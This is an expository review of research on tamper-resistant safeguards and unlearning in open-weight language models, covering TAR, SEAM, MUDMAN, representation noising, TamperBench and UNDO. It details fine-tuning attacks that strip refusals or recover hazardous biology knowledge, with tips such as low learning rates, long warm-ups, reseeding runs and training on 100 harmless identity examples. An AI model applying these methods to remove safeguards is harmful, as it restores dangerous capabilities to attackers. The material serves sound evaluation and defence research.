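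| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Ability, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

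Attacks at the higher learning rates made the model collapse as intended, and its general score fell to about half its original value. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered the model's general score by less than a point, far less than TAR did. When the developers removed the cosine term, the attacks no longer damaged general ability, so this term causes the collapse.

The attack with the lowest learning rate in the table, 2 × 10⁻⁵, was the most successful. Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main set met this standard, but the attack at 2 × 10⁻⁵ did, with a harmfulness of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model was still much more harmful under the same attack. The result suggests that an attacker should begin with low learning rates against a defence of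 this kind.

An attacker could also train on harmful and harmless data together. A small step can lower both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If both gradients are scaled to length 1, a step against their sum lowers each loss at a rate proportional to 1 + cos(g_a, g_b), which is small but positive when the cosine is −0.9. The trap's effectiveness therefore depends on how close to opposite the gradients are, and that may change as the attack updates the weights.

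Wang and colleagues tested data mixtures that were up to 20% harmful. At 20%, the harmfulness score was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it. The model's general ability stayed at 50.8%, so here SEAM kept harmfulness low without the collapse. They report that SEAM also withstood attacks that added a penalty for losing general ability, but they name attacks designed to preserve capabilities as an open problem.

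Even if the model collapses as intended, the attacker loses only that copy and can try again from the original file with different settings. That file may still contain the harmful knowledge, because SEAM is designed to make the model collapse, not to remove the knowledge.

### AntiDote: an attacker that learns to write adapters

TAR's weakness against low-rank adapters suggests including them in the simulated attacks. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) does this by training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network, to generate malicious adapters for the model being defended.

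The training has two levels. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the hypernetwork's weights φ to make θ + Δ as harmful as possible, where Δ is the adapter the hypernetwork generates, and the defender chooses θ to make θ + Δ harmless again. The hypernetwork replaces TAR's inner loop. The defender can use the hypernetwork to generate an adapter, and improve the hypernetwork over time, instead of fine-tuning a fresh copy for 64 steps in every round.

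This lets the simulated attacker adapt as the defence changes. However, a low-rank adapter can change the weights only in restricted ways. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Sanyal and colleagues explicitly want to resist attackers who fine-tune all the weights, so full fine-tuning is an especially important held-out attack to test.

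### MUDMAN: unlearning through the attacker's copy

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* by Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) comes closest to using meta-learning for removal. It starts from the problem that ordinary unlearning can't further reduce knowledge a model has stopped using, because the gradient on the weights that store that knowledge is close to zero, as with the closed gate in the toy model.

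A simulated attacker might help the defender find knowledge that lies dormant in the model. Fine-tuning a copy on the forget set would reactivate that knowledge, so the defender could compute gradients that reach it. Sondej and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it by examining the weights.

MUDMAN trains one attacked copy alongside the main model and replaces the copy with a fresh one at regular intervals. In each round, it trains the copy a little further on the forget set, computes an unlearning gradient from the copy, and applies that gradient to the main model. The developers found this more effective than training several short-lived copies.

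MUDMAN filters the unlearning gradient before applying it. For each weight, let u be the unlearning gradient and r the gradient of the retain loss, averaged over recent batches. The filter keeps u if it has the same sign as r and otherwise sets it to zero. Suppose a model has two weights, with u = (3, −2) and r = (1, 4). An unfiltered step of size η would change the retain loss by −η · (3·1 − 2·4), an increase of 5η. The filter sets the second entry of u to zero, so the step lowers the retain loss by 3η. To a first approximation, every filtered update therefore improves general performance or leaves it unchanged. In TAR, unlearning updates can harm general performance, and training on the retain loss repairs the damage.

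MUDMAN also rescales each unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradients shrink late in training, which slows progress. In a test on the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this raised the post-relearning loss on the forget set from 4.8 to 8.5.

The experiments covered three models with up to about 1 billion parameters and two unlearning targets, Python programming and molecular biology. For biology, Sondej and colleagues allowed MMLU to fall by at most one percentage point, much less than TAR lost. They then retrained each model on biology texts and tested it on WMDP. A model that had never gone through unlearning scored 43.5% after the same training. The researchers report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40% and that the filter accounted for most of the improvement.

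The comparison used a modified version of TAR, with a single training loop and no initial safeguard. Leaving out the safeguard may not matter much, since the score after attack was almost the same without it in TAR's own ablation. A bigger concern is that the developers chose each method's settings with an automated search that selected for performance after the same relearning attack they report. All the methods were treated equally, but the attack wasn't held out. The baseline of 43.5% is also only 18.5 points above guessing, which leaves little room for the test to show differences in knowledge.

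Some of Sondej and colleagues' explanations suggest that MUDMAN suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Unlearning worked best when they changed only the first layer of each feed-forward block, which controls whether the block's neurons switch on. They suggest that switching neurons off prevents relearning, because the gradients on an inactive neuron's incoming and outgoing weights vanish and training can't easily change them. If so, part of MUDMAN's resistance comes from inactive neurons, the same problem that the attacked copy was supposed to overcome. They acknowledge that their experiments can't settle whether the method removes knowledge or makes it harder to recover, and they recommend an attack that trains the model on some facts and tests it on others.

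In a follow-up, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that filtering individual weights still allows considerable damage to other knowledge. When a model unlearned that Paris is the capital of France, the unfiltered update weakened the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much as it weakened the Paris fact. They then used a third fact, about Rome, to identify the weights that should stay unchanged. Filtering weight by weight reduced the damage to the Madrid fact to 33% of the intended effect, while filtering whole rows and columns of the weight matrix reduced it to 5%.

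The damage seems to affect relearning as well as usefulness. In 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, an attack could reverse only the unlearning done after the retain loss had risen by more than 0.1%. Sondej and Yang's explanation is that unlearning often breaks general concepts that the hazardous facts depend on, and that an attacker's data can repair those concepts even if it doesn't contain the facts. Their new method, which doesn't simulate an attacker, removes common features from the activations and gradients before each update, so that unlearning acts mainly on what is specific to the target facts.

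## Independent re-evaluations under changed attack settings

Developers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, and a real attacker may choose differently. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tests two published defences with small changes to the original attacks. The defences are TAR, the meta-learned method by Tamirisa and colleagues, and representation noising, which protects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning attacks, because the developers had claimed resistance only to those. Even so, changing the order of the training data was sometimes enough to break the defences.

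### The two defences

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published representation noising in 2024. It trains a model to minimise

L_retain(θ) − α · L_harmful(θ) + β · L_noise(θ)

The first term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. The second raises its prediction loss on harmful answers. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from normally distributed random noise. If these activations carry no information, an attacker should have nothing to recover by fine-tuning. The objective does not simulate an attacker. Its developers reported that a defended Llama-2 chat model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but warned that high learning rates could break the defence.

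Qi and colleagues tested the two biology models that TAR's developers had released. The developers had replaced the first model after finding a problem with its training data, and most of the tests used the second at their request. Qi and colleagues ran four attacks from TAR's original evaluation and two of their own, each for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate. They repeated each attack five times with different random seeds, which determine the order of the training texts.

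### Repeating the same attack

The original test of representation noising involved no randomness, because the attacker always used the examples in the same order and the model always chose the most probable next token. Qi and colleagues kept the developers' code, data and learning rates but shuffled the examples. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one under the same attack.

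The results for TAR were similar. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to only about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated these three attacks, the TAR model scored over 60% in the best run of each. It had scored 28.1% before the attacks, and the original Llama-3 model 71.1%, so the best runs recovered at least 74% of the lost accuracy.

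An attacker can keep repeating a run until one succeeds. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.2 on each independent run, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. A developer who ran the attack only once would have an 80% chance of seeing it fail and might conclude that the defence worked.

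Repeating these attacks also takes little computation. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical 1,000-step run on TAR takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. They used four H100 GPUs, but the work amounts to less than 40 minutes on one H100 at a plausible speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Building TAR required simulating 48 times as many fine-tuning steps.

The shuffling fault in TAR's original tests hid how sensitive the defence was to the order of the data. TAR had probably adapted in part to the data orders that the test attacks shared with its simulated attacks. If so, it overfitted to its simulated attacker even when the test attack used the same kind of data and learning rate.

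### Changing the software and the training settings

Qi and colleagues then rewrote the attacks using a standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face. With this program, the model defended by representation noising was consistently as vulnerable as the undefended one.

An error in the loss may have weakened the developers' attack code. The code trained the model to predict every token in an example, including the question and the padding (filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long), so part of each update went to tokens unrelated to giving harmful answers. Qi and colleagues corrected this, but they also changed other details and did not measure how much the correction contributed.

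Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test examples appeared in the data used to train the defence and in the data used for the attack. This overlap could have made either the defence or the attack look better, because both had trained on test questions. They therefore built separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions. Under attack, the defended and undefended models again showed no significant difference.

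The standard program also made attacks on TAR more reliable and generally more successful, and changing the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect. Many fine-tuning runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. One of TAR's original test attacks used a short warm-up followed by a constant rate, and its results varied widely between runs. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up and then gradually lowered the rate, the attack always restored much of the model's accuracy on the biology questions.

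Measurements during the attacks suggest why. Without a long enough warm-up, the gradients became extremely large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients changed the weights too much and damaged the model. But the attacks used AdamW, with which a larger gradient doesn't by itself make the step longer. More likely, the loss was so steep that even a step of ordinary length overshot. In either case, smaller steps at the start help the attacker, and in the runs that used them the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

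TAR uses entropy as the defender's loss to try to make the defence last beyond the start of an attack. The new results suggest that the finished model still depends heavily on early disruption, at least against some attacks.

Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters also largely broke TAR. TAR's developers had reported this in their original evaluation. Qi and colleagues confirmed it and criticised the developers for not giving the result more prominence, since adapters are commonly used.

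TAR's simulated attackers all trained the model's full weights without a warm-up, so TAR had not trained against either the adapter attack or the new schedule. The success of both attacks indicates that TAR's resistance was partly specific to the attackers it simulated. A defence can overfit in this way whether it removes knowledge or suppresses it, so these results alone don't show which one TAR does.

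### Training on other text

Most of the attacks on TAR trained the model on the forget set, which makes it hard to tell recovery from new learning. The attacks used about 6,000 passages from this set, so a 1,000-step run with 64 passages per step goes through all of them roughly ten times. In the most reliable attack, the loss fell close to zero, so the model had probably memorised much of the text. Some of the gain on WMDP could therefore come from biology that the attack taught the model, even if TAR had removed the original knowledge. To measure this, an evaluator would have to run the same attack on a model that had never learned the material.

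In their second new attack, Qi and colleagues trained the model only on the retain set, which they did not expect to reintroduce any unlearned information. But the attack also restored much of the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, both with the developers' code and with the standard program.

However, the retain set may contain some relevant facts. Tamirisa and colleagues took both the forget and retain sets from a part of the Pile that they describe as filtered for relevance to biology. They used a language model to label the passages, then put those on cellular biology in the forget set and the rest in the retain set. The retain set has more than 42,000 passages, and some could easily contain useful information about viruses or laboratory methods. This makes the attack less decisive than one that uses completely unrelated text.

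An appendix to the study by Qi and colleagues provides stronger evidence. The TAR model had unlearned only biology, but its scores on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions had evidently fallen too. With some settings and seeds, the same attacks restored accuracy in all three subjects, even when the attacker trained only on the forget set's biology texts. The model could hardly have learned cybersecurity from those texts, so its weights must still have stored that knowledge. This shows that a score can collapse under TAR without the knowledge disappearing. It doesn't prove that the biology knowledge also survived, because TAR targeted biology directly and lowered the other scores only as a side effect.

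Qi and colleagues tested representation noising by training a protected model on 100 harmless examples. One set taught the model to adopt the identity of an obedient assistant, and another contained ordinary instructions and answers selected for their tendency to weaken refusals. Either set restored much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions, with less than half the computation of the developers' attack, which used 10,000 harmful examples. This result conflicts with the developers' description of their method as "removing information about harmful representations", because the harmless examples could not have supplied the missing information.

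### Changing the prompt

The first TAR model could answer many of the biology questions without any fine-tuning. WMDP's standard test presents each question as plain text and takes as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues added a start-of-text marker, Llama 3's usual chat formatting, or both. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions.

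| Prompt | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| With start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| With chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| With both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The start marker alone raised the first model's score by almost 16 points. In the chat format, the model often wrote a full answer instead of starting with a letter, so the standard scoring method missed some correct answers. When GPT-4o or human readers extracted the answers from the full text, accuracy rose above 45%. Much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge was therefore still in the weights and could be recovered with a trivial change to the prompt.

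The developers traced this weakness to a set of general instructions in the retain data that contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so training had preserved some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. They cleaned the data, trained a second model with the same method and settings, and no longer saw the weakness. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the second model stayed close to chance under all four prompts, although fine-tuning could still restore its accuracy.

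### Side effects

Cleaning the data made the second model much worse at discussing harmless biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions with GPT-4o's help and measured how fluent the answers were by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Higher perplexity means less natural text. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama 3, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second. When asked what microbiology is, the second model produced a string of code fragments and words from several languages.

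Both TAR models had also lost far more general ability than their MMLU scores suggested. The table gives each model's better result from two prompt formats. In the last two rows, a higher number means the model complied with more harmful requests.

| Test | Original Llama 3 | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
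| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Most of this damage did not show up in MMLU scores because MMLU only requires a model to rank four letters. Solving a mathematics problem requires several coherent sentences and an answer in the requested format, and the second TAR model often started writing nonsense partway through. Its performance also depended on details that hardly affected the original model. For example, adding the start marker reduced its programming score from 21.1% to zero.

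These losses make the low WMDP scores hard to interpret even before an attack, since a model that can't explain what microbiology is may fail questions about dangerous microbes for the same reason. Both TAR models also complied with harmful requests more often than the original model. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR training partly erased the model's earlier refusal training.

### How the claims about TAR changed

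Qi and colleagues quote an earlier version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attacks. The February 2025 version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests with up to 26 attacks. Its main results come from the second set of models and the corrected tests.

Tamirisa and colleagues agree that results at 1,000 steps depend on the order of the data. They maintain that the defence is consistent against nearly all their attacks for the first 500 steps, which is still far longer than the attacks they simulated.

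The results from Qi and colleagues don't directly refute this narrower claim, because they measured accuracy after 1,000 steps, and an attack that succeeds by then may not have succeeded by step 500. But the developers' 26 attacks didn't include the schedule with a long warm-up, so their tests don't show that TAR would withstand it for 500 steps either. The developers also still report mixed results against low-rank adapters at 500 steps. The evidence supports resistance to many, but not all, 500-step attacks.

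The gap between the earlier and later claims resembles a wider pattern. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that compared developers' claims with the results of outside tests. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defence in outside tests withstood only several hundred.

### Averages and worst cases

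The main results for TAR are averages over all the attacks, which can conceal complete failures. In the February 2025 version, the biology model averaged 35.2% on WMDP after 26 attacks. It had scored 28.1% before them, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. Suppose that four attacks had restored all the lost accuracy and the other 22 had restored none. The average would then have been

(4 × 70.5 + 22 × 28.1) / 26 = 34.6%

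which is slightly better than the published figure. The true results were less extreme, but the average alone doesn't rule out four complete breaks.

The average also depends on how many versions of each attack the developers include. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the original evaluation fine-tuned the model on the same collection of texts with different settings. Only two attacks used low-rank adapters, although those two were the most effective. Adding 20 more variations of a failed attack would have improved the average without changing the model. Averaging the three repeats of each attack has a similar effect, because an attacker needs only the most successful repeat.

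Whether the average or the worst result matters more depends on the threat. If the concern is that ordinary users will weaken a safeguard by accident, an average over typical fine-tuning runs is appropriate, provided the runs reflect what users do. For an attacker trying to recover hazardous knowledge, the worst result is more informative, because the attacker will look for the settings that work best. The attacker may still find settings that do more damage than any the evaluators tried.

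### Tests across many models

Qi and colleagues examined two defences in depth. Broader comparisons can show whether the weaknesses are common and whether a few attacks are enough to reveal them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning and safety-training methods against attacks that changed only the model's input and against attacks that changed its weights or activations, which they call model tampering.

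They found that models' resistance to the various attacks lies in what they call a "low-dimensional robustness subspace", meaning that a few underlying numbers per model account for much of the difference in how models respond to many attacks. In the simplest case, each model would have a single robustness score, which an evaluator could estimate from a few attacks and use to predict the results of others.

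The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of held-out input attacks. Tampering tests can therefore help even a company that never releases its weights anticipate new jailbreaks. But the correlation is a trend across models and attacks, so it can't guarantee that a particular defence has no unusual weakness, such as TAR's dependence on instability in the first few steps.

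Hossain and colleagues instead search for each model's weak points with TamperBench, a public benchmark and software toolkit. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or roughly 7,500 runs in all. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, some on harmful examples and others on harmless ones, and the ninth perturbs its internal representations. This largely addresses the complaint that developers test too few settings.

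An attack counts as successful only if the model remains useful. Hossain and colleagues therefore excluded runs that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value. From the remaining runs in each set of 40, they took the one with the most harmful answers. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under their most successful attack.

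Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences, including TAR, latent adversarial training and circuit breaking. Hossain and colleagues used the defence developers' published weights, so poor reproduction of the methods can't explain the failures. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples combined with tricks from jailbreak prompts. The benchmark didn't test any models defended with sharpness-aware unlearning.

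The limit on lost ability matters when judging defences like TAR, which can keep a score low by making the attacked model useless. Under this limit, neither the attack nor the defence gets credit for a broken model. The threshold isn't very precise, though, because Hossain and colleagues used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that scores 40%, a 10% relative drop is four percentage points, about twice the standard error of a single measurement. Choosing the most harmful of 40 runs also favours runs that scored high partly by chance. These errors could shift individual scores but are unlikely to explain why every model failed.

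TamperBench provides little evidence about whether unlearning removes knowledge, because these experiments measured refusals. A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge needed to answer it. The toolkit can also test models that lack the relevant knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues did not focus on them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning can also fail without any training.

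### What a higher cost is worth

In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance makes attacks take more effort at first, but that attackers can eventually get around it and developers should use it alongside other measures. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may increase the effort an attacker needs in some cases. Earlier unlearning methods could fail within 20 steps, so a defence that lasts for several hundred steps against many attacks is some progress.

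How much this deters attackers depends on their budget. At the speed assumed above, 40 attempts to break TAR, the most TamperBench allows for each attack, would take about a day on one GPU, which even an attacker with a modest budget could easily afford. Finding the right approach may require more skill than ordinary fine-tuning, which could stop some people. But once someone succeeds, they can publish the altered weights, and others can download them without repeating the attack.

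Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state the limits of their claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a language model would specify which weights the attacker may train, on what data, within what range of settings and for how many steps. Outside testers could then search that range for a failure. Even a narrow claim could be useful to a developer who mainly wants to keep customers from weakening a safeguard by accident. However, the attack on representation noising with 100 harmless examples shows that protection against accidental weakening also needs testing.

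## Comparisons with held-out facts and with models that never learned the material

Many of the attacks on TAR trained the model on the texts it should have forgotten, so they may have taught it the material again. An evaluator can rule this out by testing the model on forgotten facts that are not in the attacker's data. The evaluator can also check by running the same attack on a model that never learned the material and comparing how quickly the two models learn.

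### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949, and that a developer had trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the fact. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which of the two worlds they came from. In symbols,

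I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to the question, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly divide the forgotten facts into a set T, which the attacker gets, and a set V, which the attacker doesn't. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T and then tests it on V. If the facts are independent of one another, training on T gives the model no information about V, so any gain on V must come from information still in the weights. V corresponds to the other 99 facts in the toy model with the shared gate. The attacker can also train for a long time without distorting the result, whereas an attack that trains and tests on the same facts has to be short.

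The design needs facts that don't help with one another, and these are hard to find. Deeb and Roger made four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- the years of major twentieth-century events
- MMLU questions, with the subjects grouped into ten categories that have little in common
- 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates and questions that test a skill
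- invented names paired with random birth years

No model knows the invented birthdays from pretraining, so the researchers taught them to the model by fine-tuning before making it unlearn them.

They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences stating the facts for unlearning, but used 628 multiple-choice questions for the attack and 157 for the test. The main results include only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retained material.

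For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the attack brought accuracy on V back close to its original level. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a recovery rate of at least 88%, defined as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack

The denominator is therefore the original model's score after it has also trained on T. This is sensible because practice with the question format may help both models. But the recovery rate makes the attack look more successful than the recovered share used in earlier sections does, because it doesn't subtract the unlearned model's score before the attack. Suppose the original model scores 70% after training on T, and the unlearned model goes from 30% to 61.6%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the attacker has regained only 79% of the lost accuracy. A model that guesses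 at random would still have a recovery rate of 36%. Training on wrong answers had also lowered accuracy less than the other methods had, so there was less to recover in that case.

Neither point is a defense of RMU or gradient difference, which did lower accuracy on V and then lost most of that protection. Stronger unlearning didn't help much either. On the historical events dataset, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model had lost a great deal of harmless ability, with accuracy on the retained material down to 25%. The attack still brought accuracy on V back to a high level, so the model had kept the facts it was meant to lose.

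On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. The reference model, a copy of Llama 3 that had never seen the birthdays, reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after training on T. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%, and with so few test questions the margin of error is up to 5.5 points. The test can therefore hardly distinguish a model unlearned with gradient difference or wrong answers from one that never knew the birthdays, which is about the best evidence of removal that such a test can give.

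This result may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate robustness. This warning applies to TOFU, a benchmark that fine-tunes models on facts about invented authors. The result is also fragile, since the attack did recover the information with an earlier version of the dataset that contained a few repeated names with different birthdays.

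### When held-out facts stay hidden

Low accuracy on V can also mean that the attack failed to find the knowledge. To check for this, Deeb and Roger built a model with knowledge in a known location. They taught Llama 3 the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The frozen layers therefore still contained the knowledge. They also required the model to remember other people's birthdays, so that the unlearning training couldn't suppress all birthdays in the same crude way.

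Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still answered 82% of the retained questions correctly. Training on T then brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%. The test thus detected knowledge that the model had suppressed separately for each person. But Deeb and Roger accept that the test might fail if the model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network. In the toy model, each fact would then have its own gate, and opening the gates for T would leave those for V closed.

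A defence that makes training unstable can also keep accuracy on V low. A model protected by SpecDef, for example, would pass a careless version of this test while retaining all its knowledge. The evaluator therefore has to try many training settings and check that the attacked model still works. When Deeb and Roger attacked representation noising with a wider range of learning rates and training lengths, the defended model recovered as much accuracy as the original model gained from the same training.

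They did not run the test on latent adversarial training, sharpness-aware unlearning or a meta-learned method. They mention TAR only to note that attacks with low-rank adapters already defeat it. Xiao and colleagues later used the same kind of split for their attacks on RMU. Qi and colleagues came closest to running the test on TAR, though accidentally, when training on biology texts restored scores in chemistry and cybersecurity.

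### Two models with the same outputs

Deeb and Roger object to relearning speed as a measure because it usually comes without a baseline. If a model regains its knowledge after 200 steps, that could be fast or slow. A never-trained reference model supplies the missing number:

relative cost of relearning = steps the unlearned model needs / steps the never-trained model needs

where both models have to reach the same score under the same attack. A value far below 1 means that the weights still hold something useful to the attacker, and removal should give a value near 1. A value well above 1 would be suspicious, since it means that the defence hinders learning that would be new to any model.

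This comparison is hard to run because it requires pretraining a reference model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, did so at a small scale. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the ability to unlearn. The reference model had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In a second setting, they aimed to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model while keeping addition and subtraction. That reference model was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

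Their first experiment gave unlearning an ideal target. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the reference model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible next tokens of

p · log(p / q)

where p is the reference model's probability for the token and q is the trained model's. It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The loss came close to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved almost exactly like one that had never read Korean. No objective that looks only at a model's outputs could ask for more. Lee and colleagues also trained a third network, which started from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

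They then attacked all three models by training them on the forget set for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and taking the attacker's best result at each point. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model. The network that had started from random weights relearned it at nearly the same speed as the reference model. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

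The bilingual model and the fresh network had the same architecture, nearly the same outputs and the same attack to face. They differed in the weights they had started from, so the head start must have come from what the bilingual model's weights kept of its earlier training. The experiment demonstrates the gap in the theory, because it shows that a model can do almost perfectly on a loss computed from outputs while its weights still store the ability.

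The result is stronger evidence against ordinary unlearning than against methods that simulate an attacker. TAR, for example, scores the model's outputs after a simulated fine-tuning run, and such a run would have exposed the difference between the two students. Simulating an attacker therefore gives the defender information that output matching alone does not, but only about the simulated attacks.

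### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

A developer unlearning something doesn't have the reference model's outputs to copy, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a maximum-entropy method, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-set text. The maximum-entropy method raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, while the loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. They then distilled the unlearned model by training a randomly initialised network to reproduce its outputs.

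The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model. This is probably because a new network starts with no knowledge and can learn only from the outputs it copies. If the unlearned model's outputs on Korean text are close to uniform, the new network can learn almost no Korean from them, even if the unlearned model's weights still store it. Distillation therefore leaves the suppressed knowledge behind, provided that the suppression is good. RMU performed worse in the arithmetic setting, where it left the model with 62% accuracy on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

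Training a fresh network costs about as much as pretraining. To save some of this, Lee and colleagues developed a variant called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which only partly erases the old weights:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, and β sets its strength. The weights are unchanged at α = 0 and entirely replaced by noise at α = 1. The damaged network is then trained to match the outputs of the unlearned model until it has recovered most of its general ability.

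The researchers measured resistance on a scale fixed by two other models. If P is the loss or accuracy on the forgotten material after the attack, then

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

is 0 for a model no better than ordinary unlearning and 1 for a model as resistant as one that never learned the material. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent on repairing the network. In arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only once α reached 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model at 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires somebody to sort all of it.

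Lee and colleagues also tested a sharpness-aware method in these experiments by adding SAM to maximum-entropy unlearning. They tried eight perturbation radii from 0.001 to 0.1 and attacked the models for 40 and for 500 steps. SAM and representation noising lost much of their protection as the attacks grew stronger, while UNDO stayed close to the reference model. By this measure, SAM had not removed Korean or multiplication. However, the models were tiny, and the abilities targeted for unlearning made up a large part of what the models had learned. This is very different from removing a few dangerous facts from a large model.

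UNDO did less well on the harder problem of unlearning the WMDP material in Google's Gemma-2-2B. It again slowed relearning compared with ordinary unlearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by nearly five percentage points, and SAM and representation noising offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They repaired the network with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google had used for pretraining, so they could damage it only lightly. With α = 0.25 the MMLU score recovered to 49%, compared with 55% for the original. With α = 0.6, the value that had worked for the small models, it stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing. They had no version of Gemma that had never been trained on the hazardous material, so nobody can say how close any of the methods came to removing it.

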